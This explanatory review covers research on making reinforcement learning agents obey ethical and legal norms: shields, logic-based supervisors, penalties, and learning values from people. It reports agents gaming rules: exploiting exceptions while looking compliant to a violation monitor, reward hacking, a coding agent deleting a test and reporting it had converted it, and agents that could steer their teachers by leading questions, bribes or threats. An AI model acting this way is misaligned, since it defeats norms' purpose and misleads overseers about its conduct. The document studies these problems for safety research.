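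Unethical actions are harder to rule out when outcomes are uncertain. If every available action carries some risk, the designer has to choose a threshold for acceptable risk. With a threshold of 1% per action, an agent that takes 100 independent actions at that level of risk has a 63% chance of causing at least one violation. Ashton lists two other difficulties that researchers on shields have identified. Checking the model takes a great deal of computation, and blocking actions can hinder exploration, so the agent may end up with a worse policy than it could have found.

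A shielded agent does not necessarily learn to avoid the blocked actions, because it never experiences their consequences. If somebody removes the shield after training, the agent may do what the shield used to prevent.

### Norms written in logic

Real norms have exceptions, and some apply only after somebody has broken another norm. Deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, can represent both. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of it to build a normative supervisor, a program that, much like a shield, checks the agent's options at every step.

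The supervisor was tested on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which a norm forbids eating ghosts. The maze is 20 by 11 squares with two ghosts, and Pac-Man wins by eating all the food pellets. Eating a "power pellet" frightens the ghosts for a while, and the game then awards 200 points for eating one. At each step, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts. It also has rules that define which moves count as eating a ghost. If a frightened ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it, so a theorem prover can derive a ban on moving north from the ban on eating ghosts. The supervisor removes the banned moves, and Pac-Man makes the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

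The table shows the results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts, over 1,000 games for each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Also stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also stay out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The supervisor prevented about 98% of the ghost deaths without retraining the agent or reducing its chance of winning. Nearly all the remaining deaths happened when frightened ghosts approached Pac-Man from both sides of a corridor, so every available move, including standing still, could lead to eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this position and a similar one in a dead end are the only ones where Pac-Man has no compliant move.

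The last two rows show the results of norms meant to keep Pac-Man out of such positions altogether. Without power pellets the ghosts never become edible, so no ghost died, but Pac-Man usually lost. Its policy was trained without these norms and kept recommending a move that the supervisor had banned. The next-best move was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man could stay in one place until a ghost caught it. Under the strictest norms it could not win at all, because some of the food was in the forbidden areas.

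When every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each action by the norms it would satisfy and those it would break, and permits the actions with the best score. This is a crude way to settle a serious dilemma because it gives every norm the same weight. An action that breaks one norm against killing would score better than an action that breaks two norms of politeness.

The designer can refine the supervisor's choice by adding a norm for when Pac-Man cannot avoid breaking one. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that required Pac-Man to stand still if it ate a ghost. In a position where every available action broke a norm, moving towards either ghost then broke two norms and standing still broke only one, so the supervisor selected standing still.

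An exception is a rule that lifts a ban in stated circumstances. In another game, a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and sells them at a market. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, which is forbidden, but the merchant may pick up wood if it is carrying none. The designer can add such an exception without rewriting the ban or retraining the agent, although an agent may learn to trigger an exception on purpose.

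Neufeld and colleagues used the merchant game to test whether an ordinary shield, written in temporal logic, could enforce the same norms. It could handle the rule about wood, but not a pair of norms under which the merchant must avoid dangerous areas and, if it enters one anyway, must give bandits its goods. A formula that required full compliance kept the merchant at home, because every route out passed through a dangerous area. When they dropped the ban and kept only the duty to hand over the goods, the most profitable route led through both dangerous areas. The normative supervisor produced the intended behaviour. The researchers worked out the merchant's routes under the temporal formulas by hand, because the software for building the shields was still in development.

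Translating norms into temporal logic also becomes impractical as the environment gets more complex, because the translation algorithm checks every combination of the labels that describe a state. With 20 yes-or-no labels there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. The algorithm needs to run only once, before training, but with too many labels even that one run can't finish.

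### Agents that learn with their norms

Pac-Man got stuck because it learned its policy before the norms were applied. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) instead uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. The agent can then learn to take its norms into account when planning, but it has to break them to be punished, so this version loses the main advantage of a shield.

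The "restraining bolt" technique also shapes what the agent learns. The original version, from 2019, gives the agent extra rewards for behaviour that satisfies rules written in logic. This causes trouble with conditional norms, such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop". In logic, the rule is also satisfied whenever no pedestrians are there, so an agent could earn rewards by delaying its task on an empty road. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues introduced a normative version that penalises violations instead.

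In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan made each norm a separate objective and ranked the norms by importance. According to their summary in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an algorithm calculates penalties large enough that an optimal agent breaks norms as little as possible, with priority for the highest-ranked ones. They tested this in a small resource-gathering grid world. One agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market before a deadline, and the market norm ranked higher. The agent entered a dangerous area once, because it had no other way out, and later took a safe route although a dangerous one offered more resources. This guarantee, like the earlier one for ethical weights, covers only agents that find an optimal policy.

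Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express norms as constraints on probability, separate from the reward. For instance, the agent must have at least an 85% chance of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the constraint, then goes through the states one by one, looking for an action that raises the return while keeping the probability of success high enough. It stops when no such change is left. Calculating these probabilities requires an exact model of how the environment responds to each action.

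Makarova and Abbas present a proof that every policy their algorithm produces meets the constraint and that changing the action in a single state cannot improve the final policy. However, the check in the published algorithm looks too weak to guarantee this. It compares the required level with the chance of success from the state where the action changes, but the constraint applies to the chance from the start. Suppose the agent must have a 50% chance of reaching its goal, and it has a 50% chance of arriving at a junction from which it always succeeds. A higher-reward action at the junction succeeds 60% of the time. This action passes the check, but it lowers the chance of success from the start to 30%. Recalculating the chance from the start after each change would fix the problem.

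Even with that repair, the final policy may be far from the best one that meets the constraint. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on environments with four and six states. In the larger one, under the hazard constraint, it got stuck on an inferior policy. When they allowed some random changes, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

Some moral duties require an agent to act, and a shield that only blocks actions cannot fulfil them. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, illustrates this with a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, and people who have fallen in and will drown without help. In Dargasz's design, a shield can stop the robot from pushing anyone, while a separately trained network carries out rescues.

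A reasoning module decides which duties apply. It contains rules that link facts to obligations, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them", and an order of priority for cases in which the robot can't fulfil every obligation. The robot learns these rules from a "moral judge". When it ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds the rule. Early tests in simulated bridge worlds showed that a prototype could learn rules this way and act on them. The judge in these tests was a simple program with fixed rules. The design is meant to guarantee that the robot's behaviour follows from its reasons, but whether those reasons are good depends on the judge.

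### Why some laws fit better than others

Law is a useful test for constraints because legislators have already written many of them down. Ashton sorts laws by what a machine would need to know to obey them.

| What the law forbids | Example | What an agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Driving above 30 miles per hour in a town | The current state |
| Causing a state | Contributing to a disorderly market | A model of cause and effect |
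| A course of action | Careless driving | A memory of earlier actions |
| Causing a state by a course of action | Causing death by careless driving | Memory, and usually a causal model |
| Steps towards a crime | Attempted murder | Predictions of what may follow |
| Acting with a certain intent | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | A definition of intent |

Constrained learning and shields are best suited to laws that forbid certain states, and most research on safe reinforcement learning deals with such laws. A drone that must stay away from an airport breaks the rule whether it flew there or the wind blew it there, so a program needs to check only its position. Other laws apply only if the agent caused the outcome. A trading program has not broken the law merely because the market became disorderly while it was trading, so a cost function that penalises it for every disorderly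 market will train it with penalties for disorder it did not cause.

Laws about courses of action depend on what the agent did earlier. The designer can add a yes-or-no variable to the state to record whether the agent has done something forbidden, which turns the law into one about states. But 20 such variables can multiply the number of states by about a million. Temporal logic handles sequences more naturally, which is one reason to prefer a shield for such laws.

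Actions that are unethical because of their intent are the hardest to rule out. In slides on the same work, Ashton uses the example of GameStop, whose shares private investors bought in a coordinated campaign to force the price up. Buying a share because its price seems likely to rise is ordinary investment, but buying it to drive the price up is market manipulation. The two purchases can be identical, so a shield that checks only actions and prices can't distinguish them.

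Ashton suggests that an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent desires it. A reinforcement learning agent's estimates of the value of different states offer some evidence of what it "desires", but they seem unlikely to establish intent on their own. Any trader who owns a share will place a high value on a rise in its price, including traders who did nothing to cause it. The test of foreseeability can be more objective. If an outside judge decides what was foreseeable, an agent cannot escape responsibility by having a poor model of the world.

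Ashton considers ethical constraints harder than legal ones because they have no agreed source. Moral disagreements may never be resolved, whereas a court can eventually settle whether an act was legal.

### Constraints in an open world

The environments in these experiments had a few hundred squares at most, and some had only a few states. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) observe that most methods for making agents follow norms suit modest state spaces. They have since combined restraining bolts with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to enforce norms in a more complex environment. The methods are also hard to compare. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams seldom share test environments and usually compare their agents with ones that have no ethical component.

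Open worlds are hard to constrain partly because of their size, and partly because an agent that can dig, build, shoot and start fires has many ways to cause a death. Rules can miss cases even in Pac-Man, where the only way to eat a ghost is to enter its square while it is frightened. In a variant that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and the blue ghost once entered a power pellet's square at the same moment. The ghost became edible after Pac-Man had committed to its move, and Pac-Man ate it without breaking any of the supervisor's rules.

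If designers count animal deaths, they don't have to list in advance every way the agent could cause one. A limit on the average number of deaths can use this count, because the algorithm only needs to know afterwards how many animals died. A shield prevents violations during training, so it has to predict which actions will lead to a death. Shields therefore need the most knowledge about the world, which is a problem in open worlds because designers know the least about them.

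Imperfect detection weakens a limit too. If the program detects 60% of deaths, a limit of 0.5 recorded deaths allows about 0.83 real ones. As with penalties, the agent gains by shifting towards causing deaths that the program misses, so the real number of deaths may grow as training continues.

When designers can't state which acts are forbidden, they can try to teach the agent by example. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, describe a film recommender that learns from a parent's examples which films are unsuitable for a child. It then combines what it has learned with the viewers' ratings, using a weight that the designer sets. In their experiments, the system kept to the learned constraints without losing much reward. But if the weight gives the ratings any influence, a high enough rating might outweigh the parent's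 wishes, so the method works more like a penalty than a strict constraint.

Reward hacking is possible even when a limit is perfectly enforced. Suppose an agent may kill at most 0.5 cows per episode. If killing cows increases its reward, the agent has a reason to use the full allowance, even if the designer would prefer fewer deaths. The policies that stay below the limit still fill a solid region in the space of visit counts, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to them. Within that region, any task reward useful to the agent is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer's true reward does.

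The constraint on cow deaths does not stop the agent from killing snails, for example, even if the designer also cares about them. A small change of policy may earn more task points by killing more snails while the number of cow deaths stays the same.

A shield that prevents every cow death does better for cows. If the task reward and the true reward differ only over cows, they rank all the remaining policies in the same order, so the agent can safely maximise the task reward. If they also differ over snails, maximising the task reward can still be unsafe, because the environment without the blocked actions is still a Markov decision process, normally with infinitely many stochastic policies, and the theorem still applies.

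## Can an agent keep to a rule and still defeat its purpose?

When a rule has an exception, an agent can avoid a violation either by obeying the rule or by bringing about the situation in which the exception applies. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose worldwide, partly because owners could still go out to walk their dogs. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour in learning agents, which follow the formal rules but use loopholes to get round their purpose, and calls it norm avoidance. Benoît Alcaraz develops the idea in his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*.

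### An exception worth creating

In one of Alcaraz's examples, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. The game still awards 200 points for every ghost eaten. Suppose Pac-Man loses 1 point per step and the nearest ghosts are ten steps out of its way.

| Behaviour | Extra points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps away from all ghosts | 0 | 0 |
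| Walks up to the orange ghost and eats it | 190 | 0 |
| Walks up to the blue ghost and eats it | 190 | 1 |

A penalty for violations can deter Pac-Man from eating the blue ghost, but no penalty, however large, affects what it does to the orange one, because that doesn't count as a violation. An agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward will walk up to the orange ghost. In the small Pac-Man game that Neufeld used, the best score without eating a ghost is 599, and one such exception could raise that score by up to a third.

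The exception is also badly drafted. Pac-Man can eat only frightened ghosts, which can't hurt it, so it hardly ever has anything to defend itself against. Alcaraz answers the objection that designers should simply write better norms by noting that conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computing, from integer overflows to biased data. Better drafting closes the loopholes somebody has thought of, but a learning agent may find others.

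Agents make heavy use of permissions that earn them reward. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, trained a Pac-Man agent that was allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. With one learning algorithm, it ate an average of 1.90 of the two blue ghosts available per game and only 0.05 orange ones. With another, it ate just 0.73 blue ghosts, probably because it had trouble telling the colours apart.

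That permission was unconditional, so Pac-Man didn't have to do anything to get it. In an earlier experiment by Neufeld and colleagues, Pac-Man could trigger the exception itself, because eating one ghost gave it permission to eat more. Over 1,000 games it ate 97 ghosts, of which 55 were violations and 42 were permitted by the exception. Without the exception, also over 1,000 games, it had eaten about 43 ghosts, all of them violations. The researchers suggested that the extra rewards had drawn the agent into positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. This is plausible, but the rise from about 43 violations to 55 could also be due to chance.

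### Neither open violation nor ordinary reward hacking

Norm avoidance, unlike an open violation, does not add to the count of violations, so the agent will look perfectly compliant to a designer who monitors only that count.

Alcaraz also distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking. A reward-hacking agent does badly at what the designer wanted, whereas a norm-avoiding agent may do its task very well, but in a way the norm was meant to prevent. Either can happen without the other. The distinction depends on what counts as the designer's aim. If the aim includes the norm's purpose, the task reward and the violation count together are only a proxy for that aim, and norm avoidance is a form of reward hacking.

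The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different fixes. Even with a correct task reward, the loophole remains until the designer changes how the agent treats exceptions.

### The taxi that waited for evening

Alcaraz came across norm avoidance while testing π-NoCCHIO, a supervisor that uses arguments to decide whether a norm applies. The supervisor contains "avatars", which are sets of rules that model the views of stakeholders such as a taxi company and the police. After each action, a program turns the new state into facts, and the avatars contribute the arguments those facts support. Some arguments attack others, and the norm under discussion is itself an argument.

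Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road, which a norm forbids. The company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, and this attacks the norm. The police avatar argues that there is a parking space nearby, and this attacks the company's argument. The program first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments. It therefore accepts the parking argument, which defends the norm against the company's argument, so the norm applies and the supervisor reports a violation.

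The agent learns two values for each action, its expected reward and its expected violations. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. In Alcaraz's worked example, stopping on the road for a customer is worth 100 points, and driving on to the parking space is worth 80 at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h. Stopping on the road breaks a norm, and so does driving at 70 km/h, so the agent drives at 50 km/h. This supervisor judges outcomes during training instead of filtering actions in advance. The designer can remove the avatars afterwards to keep the stakeholders' information private.

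The test world was a 10-by-10 grid in which a taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger. It lost 1 point for each slow step and 0.5 for each fast step. Fast steps broke the speed limit, but an exception allowed them when the taxi had a passenger in the evening, because it then counted as late. After two million training steps, the agent scored 77 out of a possible 79 without violations.

In a second version, the agent lost no points for time until the taxi had a passenger, and it also earned points for picking one up. It reached the highest possible score, 140.5, again without violations. But it waited until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could drive fast. The score is consistent with nine fast steps, which would have lost the agent 4.5 more points at the legal speed. If so, making the passenger wait raised the score by about 3%.

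This behaviour also looks like reward hacking, because the reward no longer depended on how long the customer waited. In the first version, every step reduced the reward, so waiting for the evening would probably have lost the agent more reward than speeding saved.

Alcaraz also tried a version in which the agent could accept one violation. This taxi cut across a pavement square to earn more reward, and the supervisor recorded the violation. The supervisor had no violation to record when the other taxi waited for evening.

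### When an exception is an excuse

Alcaraz's definition separates non-compliance from violation. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what a norm forbids, but it violates the norm only if no exception applies. An exception that applies "defeats" the norm. An action is norm avoidance if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does what the norm forbids, and it lacks an accepted excuse. There are two excuses:

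- **Outside cause:** something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- **Another goal:** the agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

The definition, read literally, requires both excuses. Yet Alcaraz accepts that a car may drive on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the only road, even though the car has only the outside-cause excuse. The definition fits his judgements only if one excuse is enough.

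It also excludes one of his earlier examples. He says norm avoidance appeared in Neufeld (2024), *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, where an agent committed violations in deadlocks it could have stayed out of. But a violation means no exception applied, so this was poor planning, not norm avoidance.

### Who defeated the norm?

To apply the excuses, the agent has to work out whether it defeated the norm itself. It learns a value $Q_D(s,a,n)$ for each state $s$, action $a$ and norm $n$. In a world without chance, this value is −1 if action $a$ leads to the norm's defeat even when the agent does its best to prevent it afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The agent is responsible if a better action was available:

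$$\exists x \in A(s): \quad Q_D(s,x,n) > Q_D(s,a,n),$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction where left leads to the orange ghost and right leads away from it. Left has a value of −1 and right a value of 0, so Pac-Man is responsible if it goes left. If the ghost has trapped it in a dead end, every action has a value of −1, so Pac-Man is not responsible. The agent remembers whether it was responsible, because approaching a ghost matters only if it later eats the ghost.

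An ordinary sum of future signals would give the wrong answer here. In Alcaraz's model, a defeated norm stays defeated and sends a signal of −1 at every step. A route with three steps left would score −3 and one with five steps left −5, so an agent on the longer route would look responsible for a defeat it could not have prevented. Alcaraz therefore uses the lowest signal along the route instead of the sum:

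$$Q_D(s,a,n) \leftarrow Q_D(s,a,n) + \alpha\Big(\min\big(D,\, \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a',n)\big) - Q_D(s,a,n)\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the signal at the current step (−1 if the norm is defeated, 0 if not), $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

The test is harsh when outcomes depend on chance. If going left gives Pac-Man a 51% chance of ending up beside the ghost and going right gives it a 50% chance, it counts as responsible if it goes left, even if all the remaining food is on the left. A small error in the learned values could also make it count as responsible. Alcaraz offers a tolerance margin for choosing between actions with nearly equal values, but his definition of responsibility doesn't include one.

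### Three remedies and six cases

Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each of which ranks the agent's aims in a lexicographic order with violations first and task reward last.

| Remedy | Order of aims |
|---|---|
| Lex | Fewest violations; least non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated; most reward |
| Lex-C (compliant) | Fewest violations; least non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated; most goals reached; least non-compliance of any kind; most reward |
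| Lex-O (opportunist) | As Lex-C, but the agent may use an exception that it created while properly pursuing another goal |

Lex alone is enough to stop Pac-Man from walking up to the orange ghost and eating it, because it ranks avoiding this kind of non-compliance above the 190 points. But Lex ignores non-compliance when something else defeated the norm. Lex-C corrects this by preferring the most compliant way to reach a goal. It ranks goals above general compliance because otherwise a car on a blocked road would never use the pavement, even if there were no other way through.

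Lex-O adds an exemption. The agent may use an exception that arises after it takes an action if that action was best for reaching some goal, kept violations to a minimum, and did not commit the agent to breaching a norm it had defeated.

Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small decision problems. The table shows whether each agent behaved correctly by his standard and includes, for comparison, an agent that only maximised reward.

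| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks a car's only road | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The same, but there is a detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. An energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | Use the optimal amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
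| 4. The same, but it can use less by sharing with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. A tram may speed only when late, and waiting for more passengers makes it late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The same, but serving a busy stop is a separate goal | Wait, obey the speed limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex-O's perfect score depends on a moral judgement about case 4. Alcaraz thinks the energy agent should benefit from an exception that its generosity created, but he says readers who disagree can use Lex-C, which would then be right in all six cases.

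Comparing the remedies with a reward-only agent makes them look more effective than they are, because that agent broke the norm in cases 3, 4 and 6. It would be more informative to compare them with an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward, as the taxi does. That agent would not break the norms openly, but it would still have a reason to create exceptions in cases 3, 5 and 6.

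### What the remedies depend on

Lex needs no information about goals, but Lex-C and Lex-O need a designer to label which activities are goals, and the moral judgement can depend on those labels. The tram behaves the same way in cases 5 and 6, waiting for more passengers. In case 5, the extra passengers only add to its reward, so waiting and then speeding is norm avoidance. In case 6, serving them is a goal, so the wait is legitimate. In an open environment, a designer would have to decide in advance which of countless activities should count as goals.

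The test worlds had only a few states and no randomness, and the agents stored their values in tables, which is impossible in a large world. Alcaraz calls his definition preliminary and offers no formal guarantee that the remedies prevent norm avoidance. The remedies also cover only one agent at a time. If one car blocks a road so that another may use the pavement, the second car has the outside-cause excuse because it did not defeat the norm itself.

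An agent that ranks avoiding violations strictly above its other aims may do nothing useful in an uncertain world. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so the car never leaves the garage. They prefer a looser ranking, in which a large gain on a lower aim can outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one. Alcaraz likewise suggests a tolerance margin for uncertain worlds, but any margin also lets the agent accept some risk of violation or norm avoidance.

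### Can an artificial agent have insincere intentions?

Alcaraz thinks norm avoidance is easier to forbid in machines than in people. A law against adopting a dog in order to go outside would also catch people who sincerely want a dog, and people can lie about their motives. He writes that artificial agents "cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions". They also have no rights, so designers can demand ideal behaviour from them.

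He is right about insincerity in the agents he tested, but only because a table of values produces no statements about its motives. Language models do produce such statements, and these can be false. The coding agent that deleted a test in Zhang's study reported that it had converted the tests. Whether that report was insincere depends on what an intention is, but designers can't assume it was sincere.

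The claim about instrumental intentions is harder to defend. Pac-Man approaches the orange ghost only because it can then eat the ghost without a violation, and learning assigns this approach a high value for that reason. This is instrumental behaviour in the ordinary sense, whether or not Pac-Man has a mind. Alcaraz himself explains the other-goal excuse in terms of "legitimate intentions" and recommends further research on agents' intentions.

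His case for strict standards does not need this claim, because a designer does not wrong an agent by denying it an exception. The people the agent serves may still lose out, for example if a tram waits for a passenger in a wheelchair and is then not allowed to make up the time.

Motives also matter, but Lex-O can't detect them. An energy agent may share with its neighbours to help them, or only because sharing lets it buy cheap energy. Its actions are the same either way, so Lex-O permits both.

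## Can an agent learn what is unethical from people?

Anyone who writes norms for an agent has to foresee exceptions to them and ways the agent might exploit them. People can often recognise wrong conduct even when they can't state the rule against it, so some researchers instead have the agent learn an ethical utility (a way of scoring behaviour) from people. The agent can learn from people's answers to questions, their conduct, or their choices between two examples of behaviour.

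### Ethics as a hidden fact

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, treat the right ethical utility as a fact about the world that the agent can't observe directly. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary kind a set of observations and a function $O(\omega \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $\omega$ when action $a$ leads to the hidden state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief $b(s)$, the probability it gives to each hidden state, and values a policy by its average over that belief:

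$$V(\pi) = \sum_s b(s)\,V^\pi(s).$$

Part of the hidden state specifies which ethical utility is correct. The agent treats a person's answer as an observation and updates its belief about that utility, so a question can be worth the penalty for asking it if the answer would lead to a better choice.

Their first example, Cake or Death, comes from a comedy sketch. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it thinks the two are equally likely to be right. It can also ask a companion, who knows the answer.

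| Policy | Score if baking is right | Score if killing is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is the best policy, but an agent with nobody to ask would kill three people whenever it thought killing was more than 25% likely to be right. This happens because wrongful killing carries no penalty in this example. If three wrongful deaths scored −30, killing would average −13.5 at even odds. The designer therefore has to supply a good deal of ethics in advance: the candidate utilities, their starting probabilities and how they compare in size. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the model makes killing three people the morally best act in one of its states, so an agent that is told killing is right will kill.

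In the second example, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. A quick route earns 10 points but, if there is a fire, has a 70% risk of destroying the robot. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 points if the person values it more than the object, and 5 otherwise. A longer route earns 6 points, with a 5% risk that the object burns, for which the penalty is 10 points. The robot loses half a point if it asks the person.

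Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire. At even odds, their published values don't support this, because the long route is worth 5.7 and asking at most 5.6. However, the 5.7 leaves out the penalty for losing the object, which is part of their own reward function. With the penalty included, the long route is worth

$$0.95 \times 6 - 0.05 \times 10 = 5.2.$$

By their figures, the quick route is worth 6.5 if the object matters more. Asking is then worth $-0.5 + (5.2 + 6.5)/2 = 5.35$ before discounting, slightly more than the 5.2 for the long route. If asking lost the robot 0.7 points instead of 0.5, it should take the long route without asking.

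Abel and colleagues see this sensitivity to penalties as a safeguard. They argue that an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because the expected penalty would be too high. This holds only if the agent already thinks the experiments are reasonably likely to be very wrong.

The model is also hard to scale. No algorithm can find the best policy for every such problem with an unlimited horizon, and the computation is intractable even with a finite one. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, adds that the designer must ensure the agent could in principle work out the right behaviour from what it can observe. The toy examples avoid that difficulty by including a companion who always knows the answer.

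### When an agent can steer its teacher

Cake or Death first appeared in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which considers a different danger. An agent that learns its values while acting on the ones it already has may gain by influencing what it learns.

In the simplest version, a design error makes the agent judge its future actions by its present values. When it thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right, it values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks which is right, it will either make one cake or kill three people, with equal probability, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people and score 1.5, so it avoids asking.

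The designer can correct this by having the agent judge each future by the values it would hold there, but the agent may still have an incentive to avoid asking or to influence the answer. Suppose it can predict that its companion will answer "cake", yet its own values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, the incentive would reverse, and it would put effort into getting "cake" confirmed. Armstrong lists ways an agent might do this, including choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, using leading questions and, in extreme cases, bribing or threatening them.

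His condition against such steering is "conservation of expected ethics". Let $C_u$ mean that utility $u$ is the correct one. For every utility $u$, action $a$ and fact $h$, the agent must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C_u \mid h, a)\big] = P(C_u \mid h).$$

An answer may move the probability the agent assigns to "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but if the agent considers both answers equally likely, the expected probability is still 0.5. If the agent expects to hear "cake", it must already consider "cake" more likely.

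The condition includes the fact $h$ because some statements mix ethics with other information. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't know which is easier to make. If a reliable source told it that the right option is the harder one, its expected score would fall from 1.5 to 1. The agent would therefore prefer not to hear this, even though its belief in "cake" would average 0.5 either way. The condition excludes this case by applying to the agent's beliefs given each fact, such as that cakes are easy to make.

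Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and thought it might be too strict. Abel and colleagues' model avoids the problem by treating the correct utility as a fixed fact that determines the answers, so the agent can't predict an answer without already believing it. But if the designer's model treats every answer as true, the agent will believe a tired companion's mistakes, even though it has no reason to manipulate the companion.

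Armstrong's alternative is to compensate the agent for changing its values. When it switches from utility $u$ to utility $v$, its new objective is

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}].$$

If the agent expected 3 points under $u$ and expects 1 under $v$, it receives $v - 1 + 3$, so it still expects 3. It therefore gains nothing by resisting or hastening the change from $u$ to $v$. But it also has no incentive to learn what is ethical, and it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

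### Learning a constraint from conduct

Questions are slow, and people act all day without being asked. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual method backwards, starting from behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. The designer usually describes each step by a few features $\phi_i$, such as whether Pac-Man ate a ghost, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{R}_w(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s').$$

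The algorithm starts with initial weights, trains a policy on the resulting reward and compares how often each feature occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations. It then adjusts the weights to bring these frequencies closer together. Behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so each algorithm needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

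Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used this method to teach Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. The agent learned from 100 demonstration games without being given the rule. The table compares the game's real rewards with the learned weights, multiplied by 1,000.

| Event | Game reward | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
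| Eats a dot | 10 | 2.84 |
| Wins | 500 | 55.07 |
| Eats a ghost | 200 | −970.59 |
| Loses | −500 | −234.34 |

A policy trained on the learned reward ate 0.03 ghosts and scored 1,269 points per game on average. The highest possible score without eating ghosts was 1,370. A second policy, trained on the game's own reward, averaged 1,676 points.

A third component, the orchestrator, chooses between these two policies at every step. It learns to predict a score for each choice. The score gives weight $\lambda$ to the learned reward and $1-\lambda$ to the game reward, and includes both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. With moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was edible and the reward-seeking policy the rest of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that the main advantage of keeping the policies separate is that an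 observer can see which one is in use at any moment.

The designer still decides how heavily to penalise eating a ghost by choosing $\lambda$, the weight on the learned penalty. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was at most 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. This change comes roughly where the penalty starts to outweigh the game's reward for eating a ghost. After rescaling, the penalty is about 930 points and the reward is 200, so the two cancel when $930\lambda = 200(1-\lambda)$, at $\lambda \approx 0.18$. The measured threshold is a little higher, presumably because the score also counts what happens later.

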